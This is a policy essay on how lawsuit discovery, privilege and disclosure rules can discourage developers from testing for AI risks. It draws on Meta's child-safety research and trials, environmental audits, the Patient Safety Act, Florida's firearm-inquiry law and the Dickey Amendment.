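Running a test can create a legal risk for the developer even if the test is perfectly contained. A test that finds a danger leaves a record that the developer knew about it, and if the model later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can ask for that record. The developer might then be in a worse position in court than if it had not run the test.

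### How a finding becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. It covers test reports, slides, drafts and staff messages. A company can ask the judge to limit who sees a confidential document, but it can't withhold the document just because it is embarrassing.

In a negligence claim, a test result can show that the company could foresee the harm and had time to reduce it. In a failure-to-warn claim, the victim has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users. An internal report is the most direct proof that the company knew.

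Knowledge matters even more for punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. In California, the victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud, and knowingly disregarding a danger to other people can count as malice. The victim would struggle to prove knowing disregard if the company had never discovered the danger.

Suppose a developer's test finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm in 30 of 1,000 conversations with simulated distressed users. The developer releases it unchanged, and a user is hurt. The user's lawyers can show the jury the developer's own figure of 3%, instead of needing experts to argue that the developer should have expected the harm. But if the developer had added a safeguard, and a second test had found one bad conversation in 1,000, the results of both tests would help it show that it took reasonable care. Test results therefore pose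 the greatest legal risk to a company that ignores them or has no good fix.

The law partly addresses deliberate ignorance by allowing a maker to be held liable for what it should have discovered. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a suit by a worker who had installed asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert in their field, and said this included a duty to test their products.

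A victim who relies on this rule has to prove what a reasonable developer would have tested and what the test would have found. That is fairly easy for a known problem, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, but much harder for a new biological capability that only a few evaluators know how to measure. The rule is also little help in claiming punitive damages. A developer that didn't test for a danger can therefore still be held liable, but it can end up paying less than one that tested and knew.

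### The economics of not looking

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). If a company pays for all the harm it causes, it has the right incentive to learn about its risks, because it also keeps all the savings from preventing harm. Under a negligence rule, the incentive depends on how courts define reasonable care. If courts ask only whether the company acted sensibly given what it knew, the company may prefer to know little. If they also ask whether it should have found out more, the company can have the right incentive to learn.

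In a hypothetical example, a product has a 10% chance of containing a hazard that would cause harm of 100. A test that always finds the hazard costs 2, and fixing the hazard costs 20. A company that tests pays 2 for the test and has a 10% chance of paying 20 for the fix, an average of 4 in total.

| Rule | Average cost of testing | Average cost of ignorance | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
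| The company pays for all harm | 4 | 10 | Tests |
| An ignorant company pays for a fifth of the harm | 4 | 2 | Does not test |
| An ignorant company pays a fifth, plus a fine of 5 for skipping a required test | 4 | 7 | Tests |
| A company that skipped a required test pays for all harm | 4 | 10 | Tests |

A company that doesn't test might pay for only a fifth of the harm it causes, because most victims can't prove that it should have known of the danger. If the average harm is 10 and testing costs 4, the company pays 2 instead of 4 by not testing, while society as a whole loses 6, the harm minus the cost of testing.

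A duty to test removes that saving, even if enforcement is inconsistent. Suppose a company that skipped a required test has to pay for all the harm in some cases and only a fifth of it in the rest. Testing would still be worthwhile if the company expected to pay in full more than a quarter of the time.

The example favors testing because it assumes the fix works completely, which AI safeguards rarely do. Suppose the fix left a quarter of the harm, and a company that had known about the hazard had to pay for all of that quarter. Testing would then cost 6.5 on average. A company liable for all harm would still test, but one that could plead ignorance and pay for only a fifth of the harm would have an even stronger reason not to.

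Insurance can further weaken a company's incentive to test. A company that learns its product is dangerous may face higher premiums than if it hadn't known. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that when insurance is available, learning about a risk can leave the company worse off, under both strict liability and negligence.

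### When disclosure rules reduce testing

Laws that make companies publish what they find create a related problem. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Customers buy less when they expect more harm. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers become suspicious when a company publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding bad results or never ran the test.

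In an invented example, a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company earns 25 if customers know it is safe, 9 if they know it is dangerous and 16 if they don't know which. Testing the product costs 2.

If the company must publish every result, testing brings in 17 on average, only 1 more than not testing, so the company does not test. If it can stay silent after a bad result and still earn 16, testing brings in 20.5 on average, 4.5 more than not testing, so it tests. Suspicious customers would make silence less profitable, but they would also make a good result even more valuable.

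Forcing companies to disclose what they know informs customers, but it can also lead companies to learn less. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Under strict liability the two rules work equally well in their model, because customers know that the company will compensate them and so don't need the information.

The model fits some AI risks better than others. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might care about a bad safety result. But the victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who never used the AI system, and some customers might prefer the more capable product. A company selling to them gains little from publishing a good result, so voluntary disclosure gives it little extra reason to test for weapons skills.

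Polinsky and Shavell also point out that forced disclosure would not have this drawback if regulators could perfectly control what companies test. In practice, regulators control testing only crudely. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and do not require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test fire resistance for 30 minutes but need not measure how toxic the smoke is. Required AI tests could have similar gaps. A developer could run the listed biology questions and never try the method that would have revealed a dangerous skill. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but leaves them much of the choice about what to test.

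### Meta's research on children

The best-documented allegation that a technology company avoided learning things for legal reasons concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on harm to young users. Six current and former researchers later alleged that Meta had responded by putting lawyers in charge of sensitive studies. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), they said the lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on Meta's virtual reality products to "establish plausible deniability".

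Two of them, Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Savage had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn described the lawyers' role more fully in his written answers to senators (Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*). He wrote that Meta's lawyers had told him some studies could not go ahead because having the data would be "risky" for the company. He claimed that the lawyers made researchers change other studies to collect less incriminating data and decided who inside Meta could see the findings. He also wrote that, with rare exceptions, lawyers had edited the results in every report he published after Haugen's disclosures.

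A letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn, citing the researchers' documents, describes an instruction not to ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. If the account is accurate, the researchers could still study teenagers but had to leave out the questions most relevant to the harm.

Meta denied the allegations. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever said they relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The company said that lawyers never edit results, that it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete data collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

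Sattizahn replied that nobody had alleged a blanket ban and that the six researchers had done many of those studies themselves. He wrote that the researchers in the interview at issue had not questioned the child or collected identifying details, and that the child's mother had agreed to discuss what had happened.

The researchers gave sworn statements and supplied thousands of pages of documents, which is much stronger evidence than informal reports from AI researchers who fear losing their accounts. But they were in open conflict with Meta, and they chose which documents to supply. The figure of 180 studies shows that research continued, but not which questions the company had removed. It is also unclear how much of Meta's motive was legal. Haugen's leak had brought bad press and congressional hearings as well as lawsuits, and "risky" could refer to any of them.

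### Internal research in the trials of 2026

Two juries saw Meta's internal documents in the spring of 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state's attorney general, who accused it of misleading users about safety and enabling child sexual exploitation. The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively as a child (KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their products and failed to warn users of the dangers, according to Financial Express' *Meta, Google hit with $6M verdict over dangerous designs for kids*.

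The documents in the Los Angeles case came from leaks as well as discovery. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* lists many of them, including a 2019 presentation with the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Another was Project MYST, a study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta carried out with the University of Chicago. It found that common parental controls, such as time limits, made little difference to compulsive use. Meta never published the study or warned parents about its findings.

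Half of the $6 million was punitive damages, which the jury awarded after finding malice, oppression or fraud (Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026)). Meta had to pay 70% of the total. Hindustan Times links Meta's larger share to the internal documents, most of which were Meta's. This is plausible, but the award does not show how much any document influenced the jury. The jurors may instead have thought Instagram did more harm than YouTube.

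In June the trial judge upheld the verdict over Meta's objection that the claim violated the First Amendment and Section 230, the liability shield for websites. The judge found enough evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman regardless of what other users had posted, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

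Section 230 normally lets a company end a case before discovery begins. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs got access to Meta's documents because the courts let the design claims proceed, and that discovery "is where the cases were won".

The sums grew in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, ending another trial (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). In October, it settled with a teenage plaintiff during a further trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

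Some commentators expect companies to do less research as a result. Vanian (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, writes that researchers' work "can become a liability". The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that companies may become less willing to examine harm to users. These are predictions, and neither article counts cancelled studies. A company's lawyers could also draw the opposite lesson from Project MYST, which would have done Meta far less damage in court if the company had published the study and warned parents.

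### AI tests in court

The New Mexico case also put an AI safety test in front of a court. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University who testified as an expert witness, had access to results of Meta's own red teaming because Meta had handed them over in discovery. Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, which reproduces an Axios report, gives figures from a document dated 6 June 2025:

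| Category tested | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy testified that Meta's chatbots broke the company's own content rules almost two-thirds of the time, but that rate was measured on prompts designed to make them fail. If one ordinary conversation in 1,000 resembled those prompts, a failure rate of 66.8% would mean about seven bad answers in 10,000 conversations. A jury could also mistake a higher failure rate for a sign of a worse product when it came from more thorough red-teaming.

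The state also filed internal messages about AI companions. It alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved minors' access to chatbots that safety staff had warned could have sexual interactions (LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*). Such a warning can be as useful to the other side as a formal test.

It is hard to say how much the AI evidence mattered. The case was mainly about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and the state also relied on an undercover operation that used a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) credits the university's researchers with influencing the outcome, but NYU has an obvious interest in saying so.

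More such evidence is likely to come out. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by March 2026, OpenAI was defending more than a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harm, and Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, faced similar claims. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of rushing unsafe products to market, so they have good reason to ask what the companies tested, what they found and how long the testing took. Florida has also sued OpenAI, and its claims include product liability and failure to warn.

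No court in a case of this kind appears to have considered a developer's test of whether its model could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. No developer has publicly admitted to dropping a test because a victim might later use the result against it. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish unflattering findings about their own models, so the fear of lawsuits has not made them hide everything, but it could still affect which tests they choose to run.

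### Testing through lawyers

A company can reduce the risk by having lawyers commission the red teaming. American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. If either protection covers a document, the company can usually refuse to hand it over.

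In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, so an engineer can't refuse to testify about what a model did merely because she also told a lawyer.

A court may also decide that a company would have run the test anyway. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's outside lawyers had arranged the work. The firm already had a contract with the bank for similar services, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

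AI developers would face the same difficulty. Because they test models before every major release, and have promised to do so in their safety policies, they would struggle to argue that lawyers wanted the tests only because of a possible lawsuit. A claim of privilege is more realistic for a one-off investigation after an accident, or for a lawyer's memo on what a test result means legally.

Privilege also depends on secrecy, which conflicts with good testing. A company that publishes a result usually gives up the privilege over it, and may also give it up by sharing the result with an outside evaluator or a government institute. To keep the privilege, the company has to limit who sees the findings, which can exclude the engineers who could fix the problem. According to Sattizahn, Meta's lawyers controlled who inside the company could read researchers' reports.

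Blackburn's letter alleges that Meta used attorney-client privilege to conceal research. In October 2025, a judge in the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not use the privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers advised researchers to remove or limit findings. The judge applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta described the exchanges as routine legal advice. An AI developer could lose the privilege in the same way if its lawyers advised researchers to remove or limit test findings.

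Under American evidence law, if a company makes its product safer after an accident, the victim usually can't use the change to prove that the earlier product was defective. This rule removes a reason to delay repairs, but it doesn't cover a test that found the danger before the accident.

### Environmental audits

Legislators can protect documents to which the ordinary privilege does not apply. American states have tried this longest with environmental audits, in which a company checks whether its plants comply with pollution law. Companies complained that regulators and neighbours could use the audits against them. Oregon passed the first state law protecting audits in 1993, and more than 20 states had followed by the end of the decade.

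Some of these laws grant only privilege or only immunity, but many grant both. Privilege keeps the audit report out of court, and immunity reduces or removes the penalty for a violation that the company reports and corrects.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privilege laws, arguing that they could shield offenders and cause more litigation over what was secret. In 1995 it adopted a policy that rewards disclosure instead. Under the 2000 revision, the EPA drops the punitive part of the fine if a company finds a violation through an audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60. If the company found the violation another way, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The company still has to repay any significant profit from breaking the law.

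Research gives little support to the claim that companies will audit only if the results are privileged. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, over 90% of companies that audited said they did so partly to find violations before government inspectors did. The few large and medium-sized companies that did not audit mostly saw no need to, and confidentiality was among their least important concerns. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturing plants and reported in 1998 that plants in states with audit laws were not noticeably more likely to audit.

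The evidence for immunity is better. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) compared plants that disclosed violations under the EPA's policy with plants that did not. Plants were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if their state gave immunity for violations they reported. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that companies that had disclosed violations later complied better.

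Other results are less encouraging. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported themselves with those the EPA found. The self-reported ones were mostly minor, such as missing paperwork. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied manufacturing plants in Michigan, which grants both privilege and immunity, and found that audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

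None of these studies is an experiment. Companies chose whether to audit, so a plant that reports its own violations may be better run to begin with. Privileged audits are also hard to study because outsiders can't read them. The findings on enforcement still matter for AI, because a company has more reason to look for a violation when it expects an inspector to find it. No American inspector routinely tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028.

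### The Patient Safety Act

Congress took a narrower approach to medical errors. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects such reports and advises on prevention. The analysis is confidential, and patients generally can't obtain it for a lawsuit, though a criminal court can obtain it in limited circumstances. The original medical records aren't protected, so an injured patient can still use them to prove what happened.

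The health department's inspector general surveyed hospitals and reported in 2019, 14 years after the Act, that only 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with one of these organisations. Of those, 97% found it valuable, and 80% said that its feedback had helped prevent later errors. These figures show that hospitals like the scheme, but not that it reduced injuries. Hospitals that join may also care more about safety than those that don't.

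Hospitals also remained unsure what the Act protects. In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover error reports that state law required hospitals to keep. Florida voters had given patients a right to such records in 2004, and a hospital could not take away that right by sending the reports to a patient safety organisation.

No American statute appears to give AI safety tests comparable protection. The November 2026 federal advice on leniency after cyber incidents does not cover them either. A law modelled on the Patient Safety Act could protect a developer's written analysis if the developer sent it to an independent body, while leaving the model's logs and outputs open to discovery. Other developers could then learn about a dangerous capability, which rarely happens when the finding stays with one company's lawyers.

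### What privilege would hide

A law that made internal safety research privileged would deprive victims and regulators of evidence. Parents learned about Project MYST because lawyers forced Meta to produce it, and a strong privilege could have kept it secret. The company would also choose which work to label as protected, so it could apply the label to its worst findings.

The earlier example shows why privilege alone would protect the company without getting it to test. Suppose a company that doesn't test pays for a fifth of the harm, and privilege lets a company that tested pay the same share because nobody can prove what it knew. Testing still costs 4 on average, compared with 2 for not testing, so the company still doesn't test.

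Privilege can also make a company less careful after it has tested. If the fix cost 30 instead of 20, a company whose knowledge would come out in court would fix the hazard to avoid a bill of 100. A company with privilege would expect a bill of 20, so it would leave the hazard in place.

Legislators could avoid much of this by protecting a test report only if the developer gave it to a regulator promptly and dealt with the danger before release. They could also combine the protection with a duty to test. Deciding what counts as dealing with the danger would cause disputes, since developers disagree about how well their safeguards work.

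Unlike an injured hospital patient, a victim could have the test repeated. A court could order the developer to let an expert run the same questions on the same version of the model, if the developer had kept it. The expert could then show what the model was able to do, but not what the developer had known.

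## Two American laws that restricted inquiry into gun risk

In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, from using its injury-research money to advocate gun control. The law still allowed research on guns, but the CDC largely stopped funding it. In 2011 Florida restricted doctors from asking patients about guns unless the questions were relevant, and some doctors stopped asking about guns altogether.

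### The complaints behind the Florida law

In 2010 a paediatrician in Ocala, Florida, asked a mother whether there were guns in her home. She refused to answer, and he gave her 30 days to find another doctor for her child. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2011), he asked every family this so that he could give safety advice. He also asked about swimming pools and teenagers using their phones while driving. The mother felt the question about guns invaded her privacy.

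State legislators heard about five other incidents, which the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, later listed in *Wollschlaeger v. Governor, State of Florida* (2017). In one, a doctor refused to treat a child because he wanted to know whether there were guns in the home. In another, medical staff separated a mother from her children and questioned the children about guns. Two patients heard, wrongly, that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, required them to answer. The legislators had no other evidence of a problem in a state of more than 18 million people.

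The American Medical Association had encouraged its members since 1989 to ask about guns as part of childproofing a home, and the national bodies for paediatricians and family doctors made similar recommendations.

An early draft of Florida's Firearm Owners' Privacy Act, published by the state Senate, treated a question from medical staff about gun ownership as a violation of the patient's privacy. The House approved the milder final version by 88 votes to 30, and it took effect on 2 June 2011, the day Governor Rick Scott signed it.

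### Four restrictions and a relevance exception

The Act restricted doctors and other health workers in four ways.

| Activity | Restriction | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Doctors should not ask whether a patient or relative owns a gun or keeps one at home | Doctors may ask if they honestly believe the answer is relevant |
| Recording | Doctors may not put gun ownership in a medical record | Applies only if the doctor knows the information is irrelevant |
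| Harassing | Doctors should not harass a patient about gun ownership during an examination | Applies only to "unnecessarily" harassing |
| Discriminating | Doctors may not discriminate against a patient for owning a gun | Applies only if the gun is the sole reason |

The first exception in the Florida Senate's *Medical privacy concerning firearms; prohibitions; penalties; exceptions* (2011) allowed a doctor to ask about guns if the doctor "in good faith" believed the answer was "relevant to the patient's medical care or safety, or the safety of others".

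A doctor who was unsure whether a patient's gun was relevant could not ask about it, because the exception to the ban on asking applied only if the doctor believed it was relevant. But if the patient mentioned the gun unprompted, the doctor could record it, because the recording rule covered only information that the doctor knew to be irrelevant.

The penalties ranged from a letter of reprimand to a fine of $10,000 per offence or the permanent loss of a licence. State rules adopted in 2016 set much lower penalties for most cases, with a reprimand and a $250 fine for a first violation, and at most a suspension and a $1,000 fine for a second.

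Even a baseless complaint could hurt a doctor. A single patient could start an investigation. A doctor who challenged the law also testified that many job applications and hospital forms ask whether anyone has ever reported the applicant to the state's Board of Medicine.

### Could a paediatrician ask every family?

A paediatrician might give every new family a form that asks about pools, cleaning products and guns. If she thinks any parent who owns a gun should hear how to store it, she will consider the answer relevant for every family. Taken literally, the exception protects her because it depends on what she honestly believes.

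The first appeals judges to hear the case read the exception more narrowly. They thought a doctor needed specific information about the patient, such as suicidal thoughts or violent tendencies. The full court read it in much the same way in 2017 and concluded that a doctor who gave such a form to all new patients would break the law. Under this reading, the paediatrician could ask the parents of a suicidal teenager, but not the parents of a healthy toddler.

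In an invented example, her practice has 1,000 families, and in 60 of them a child could reach a loaded gun. Only 6 of those 60 are among the 40 families that show a warning sign, so she would miss the other 54.

| Policy | Families asked | Dangerous guns found | Dangerous guns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 0 |
| Ask only after a warning sign | 40 | 6 | 54 |

The table assumes that every parent answers truthfully. The warning sign is a useful predictor, since 15% of the families that show it have a dangerous gun, compared with about 6% of the rest. But nine in ten dangerous guns are in families that don't show it. A warning sign is especially unhelpful for accidents, because a toddler does not behave differently before finding a loaded gun.

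The Board of Medicine gave doctors contradictory guidance. On 14 June 2011 it wrote to them that the law prohibited questions about guns unless the answer was relevant. On 18 July, after doctors had sued, it wrote that the law only recommended that they refrain from asking. The Board never issued a binding rule on what the restrictions meant, and the Eleventh Circuit found that the doctors' fear of discipline was still reasonable after the second letter.

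### From the first injunction to the full court

Doctors and medical organisations challenged the law soon after it took effect. Judge Marcia Cooke of the federal district court in Miami temporarily blocked the four restrictions on 14 September 2011. On 29 June 2012 she blocked them permanently, ruling that they violated the doctors' right to free speech.

The state appealed, and a panel of three judges upheld the law once in 2014 and twice in 2015, each time over the dissent of Judge Charles Wilson. The panel first treated the doctors' questions as professional conduct, which states can regulate with little interference from the courts. It then applied a moderately strict test for limits on speech, and finally held that the law would pass even the strictest test. When the full Eleventh Circuit agreed to rehear the case, it asked both sides in its *Memorandum to Counsel or Parties* (2016)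 which test should apply.

On 16 February 2017, ten of the eleven judges agreed that the rules on asking, recording and harassing violated the First Amendment. These rules limited speech on one subject by one group, and Florida had not shown that they directly served a substantial public interest. The majority used the moderately strict test and did not decide whether a stricter one applied.

The court also struck down the harassment rule on a second ground, vagueness. Judge Stanley Marcus, writing for seven judges, pointed out that a ban on "unnecessarily" harassing patients implies that some harassment is necessary. The law did not specify how to tell necessary harassment from unnecessary, or whether the doctor's view or the patient's was decisive. Marcus added that the patients most irritated by safety advice are often those who most need to hear it again.

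Florida's lawyers had replied that the doctor's own judgement would decide what was necessary. Marcus rejected this because the legislature had put a good-faith clause in the rule on asking but not in the rule on harassment. He also reasoned that if claiming good faith were always enough, the harassment rule would have no effect, except that a disgruntled patient could still put a doctor through an investigation.

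The court struck down the rules on asking and recording only because they restricted speech. It did not hold that the relevance exception was too vague, so the case does not establish how clear such an exception has to be.

The court upheld the discrimination rule because it read the rule as covering conduct rather than speech. Florida may punish a doctor who charges gun owners more or delays their test results. Wilson accepted this result but worried that doctors might still avoid asking about guns, because a patient who later complained of discrimination could use the question as evidence.

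The Florida Senate's *Medical privacy concerning firearms; prohibitions; penalties; exceptions* (2024) still includes the restrictions on recording and asking, even though courts have struck them down. A doctor who read the statute without checking the court rulings could think that the restrictions still applied.

### Florida's case on privacy and gun rights

Florida defended the law mainly as a way to protect gun rights and privacy, though it also cited its interests in access to health care and in regulating doctors. It argued that doctors should not burden patients' constitutional right to own guns. The court agreed that protecting this right is a substantial interest, but found no evidence that any doctor had taken a patient's gun or otherwise infringed the right. Doctors have no legal power to do so, and the right to own a gun does not include a right to avoid questions about it.

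Judge William Pryor, who joined the majority, wrote that a state hostile to guns could have passed the same rules to stop doctors from encouraging patients to own guns. He thought those rules would have been equally unconstitutional.

The privacy argument is stronger. Patients depend on their doctors and may not feel free to refuse a question, and people they never meet can read their medical records. Gerald Tjoflat, the only judge to dissent in 2017, emphasised the imbalance of power between doctor and patient. He also noted that the law left doctors free to talk about guns in public, and to ask patients about them when they honestly thought it relevant. In his view, Florida was setting a standard for good medical care, as states have long done.

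The majority replied that a clause nobody had challenged already let patients decline to answer, and that Florida law already limited who could see their records. None of the six incidents involved a doctor improperly disclosing that a patient owned a gun. The panel had worried that hackers might steal the records, but the legislature had not relied on that concern when it passed the law. Under the test the court applied, judges could not supply new reasons for the law.

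The law also failed to address the complaint that had prompted it. The mother in Ocala had lost her child's doctor because she would not answer questions about guns. The Act expressly left doctors free to drop patients who refused to answer, and the state's lawyers confirmed at a hearing that the legislature had intended this. A ban on dropping such patients would have protected her without restricting what doctors could ask.

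### When the law was in force

Cooke's first order blocked the law 104 days after it took effect. The panel's later rulings for the state probably did not make the law enforceable again, because an appeals ruling normally takes effect only when the court issues a formal order called a mandate, and a petition for rehearing delays the mandate. Florida could therefore probably enforce the restrictions for about three and a half months of the nearly six years between the governor's signature and the final ruling.

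Cooke's order makes the law's effect hard to measure. The Board could not have punished doctors for asking about guns in 2013, but they might still have asked fewer questions because they had not heard about the order or because they expected the state to win its appeal.

### Evidence on what doctors did

The best evidence that the law changed doctors' behaviour comes from the sworn statements of those who sued. They had routinely asked about guns, but to avoid discipline, some stopped asking, and others removed the questions from their forms or stopped keeping written records of conversations about guns. These facts were undisputed, and the court treated the self-censorship as a real injury even though the Board had not yet acted against the doctors.

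The statements describe what doctors gave up, so they are better evidence than a prediction. But they cover only people who chose to sue, who had to show that the law harmed them before a court would hear the case. The ACLU Foundation of Florida's *Amicus Curiae En Banc Brief*, which four local medical societies joined, suggests that many other doctors disliked the law, but it does not show how many of them stopped asking about guns.

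No survey appears to have measured how often Florida doctors asked about guns before, during and after the 104 days the law was in force. Isolating the law's effect would also require a comparison with doctors in a neighbouring state, because national attention to gun safety was changing over the same years.

The harm from losing these conversations depends on whether they change how people store guns. *Is Office-Based Counseling About Media Use, Timeouts, and Firearm Storage Effective?* (Barkin, Finch and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 137 paediatric practices to one of two programmes. In one, doctors talked to parents of children aged 2 to 11 about guns, television and discipline, and offered cable locks for guns. In the other, doctors gave parents a handout on reading. After six months, use of cable locks had increased in the first group relative to the second,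 according to parents' reports.

*Effectiveness of Interventions to Promote Safe Firearm Storage* (Rowhani-Rahbar, Simonetti and Rivara, 2016) reviewed seven controlled studies of counselling. Storage improved in all three studies that gave out a safety device, but in only one of the four that relied on advice alone, so the devices may have mattered more than the counselling.

These results suggest that the law did little harm where a doctor would only have asked about guns, but more where the doctor would also have provided a gun lock. The studies measured how people stored their guns, not how many shootings the locks prevented. Asking can also help in ways these studies did not test, such as prompting a family to move a gun out of the house while a relative is suicidal.

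### What the Dickey Amendment forbade

The federal case began with a 1993 study, funded by the CDC, in which Arthur Kellermann and colleagues linked a gun in the home to a higher risk of homicide there. Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, accused the CDC of pursuing an "emotional antigun agenda". In 1996 Congress adopted his amendment, which bars the agency from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Schwartz (2019) explains in a briefing for Congress, *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*, that the amendment lasts one year at a time, so Congress has had to renew it in each spending bill.

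The amendment did not forbid research. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, makes this point in the amendment's defence and argues that the CDC and the researchers it funded had openly campaigned for gun control for more than a decade. Taxpayers can fairly object to paying for a campaign they oppose, and a health agency that takes sides may lose the trust of gun owners whose behaviour it wants to change.

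It was hard to tell where research ended and advocacy began. For example, a CDC-funded study might find fewer accidental deaths among children in homes with locked guns. That finding is research. If the researchers add that parents should lock up their guns, they are giving health advice. If they recommend a law requiring locks, a critic could reasonably say they are promoting gun control. A critic might say the same of the finding alone, since supporters of such a law would be sure to cite it.

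Schwartz notes that a federal employee who deliberately spends money on something Congress has not funded can go to prison for up to two years. The CDC could reduce the risk of a mistake by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to rule on a study in advance.

Congress also redirected money from gun research. The CDC's injury centre had spent $2.6 million on gun studies the year before, according to its then director, Mark Rosenberg, in an article by Lockwood (2018). The Pew Charitable Trusts (2018) describes the change as an annual cut of that amount. According to Schwartz, whose account is more precise, an earlier bill would have cut the money, but the final one kept it, and the accompanying report directed the CDC to spend the same sum on traumatic brain injuries. Such a report does not normally bind an agency, but an agency that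 ignores one risks angering the committees that set its budget.

### The fall in funding and publications

Stark and Shah produced the best-known measure of the shortage in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (2017). They totaled the medical publications and federal research funding for each of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States between 2004 and 2015. They then used each cause's death rate to predict the funding and publications it would have if it followed the general pattern.

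| Gun violence, 2004–2015 | Predicted | Actual | Actual as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Publications | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

Relative to its death rate, gun violence was the least researched of the 30 causes of death and the second least funded, after falls. It killed about as many people as sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, but received about 0.7% as much funding.

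The sepsis comparison angered critics, according to The Trace (2017). It is open to question, because sepsis often contributes to deaths that official figures attribute to another disease. But the main result rests on the pattern across all 30 causes, so it does not depend on sepsis.

The amendment may not explain the whole gap. Research on falls received even less funding relative to their death rate, although no law discouraged it. Stark and Shah found that research on injuries in general received little support.

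The $2.6 million could not account for much of the gap either. If the CDC had kept spending that sum every year from 2004 to 2015, it would have added about $31 million, or roughly 2% of the shortfall. Gun research was already small before Congress acted. The amendment may have stopped it from growing, but a study that starts in 2004 cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

A comparison of publications before and after 1996 is more helpful. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues compared publications on guns and young people with publications on other leading causes of death. According to Stark and Shah, the study found that gun publications grew less than expected between 1991 and 2010. This design accounts for the general growth of medical publishing, but not for other changes that affected only guns,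 such as the fall in gun homicides during the 1990s.

The Huffington Post reports a more dramatic figure from another study, a 64% fall in publications on gun violence between 1998 and 2012. Both results could be right if the 64% refers to the share of all publications that dealt with guns, rather than to their number.

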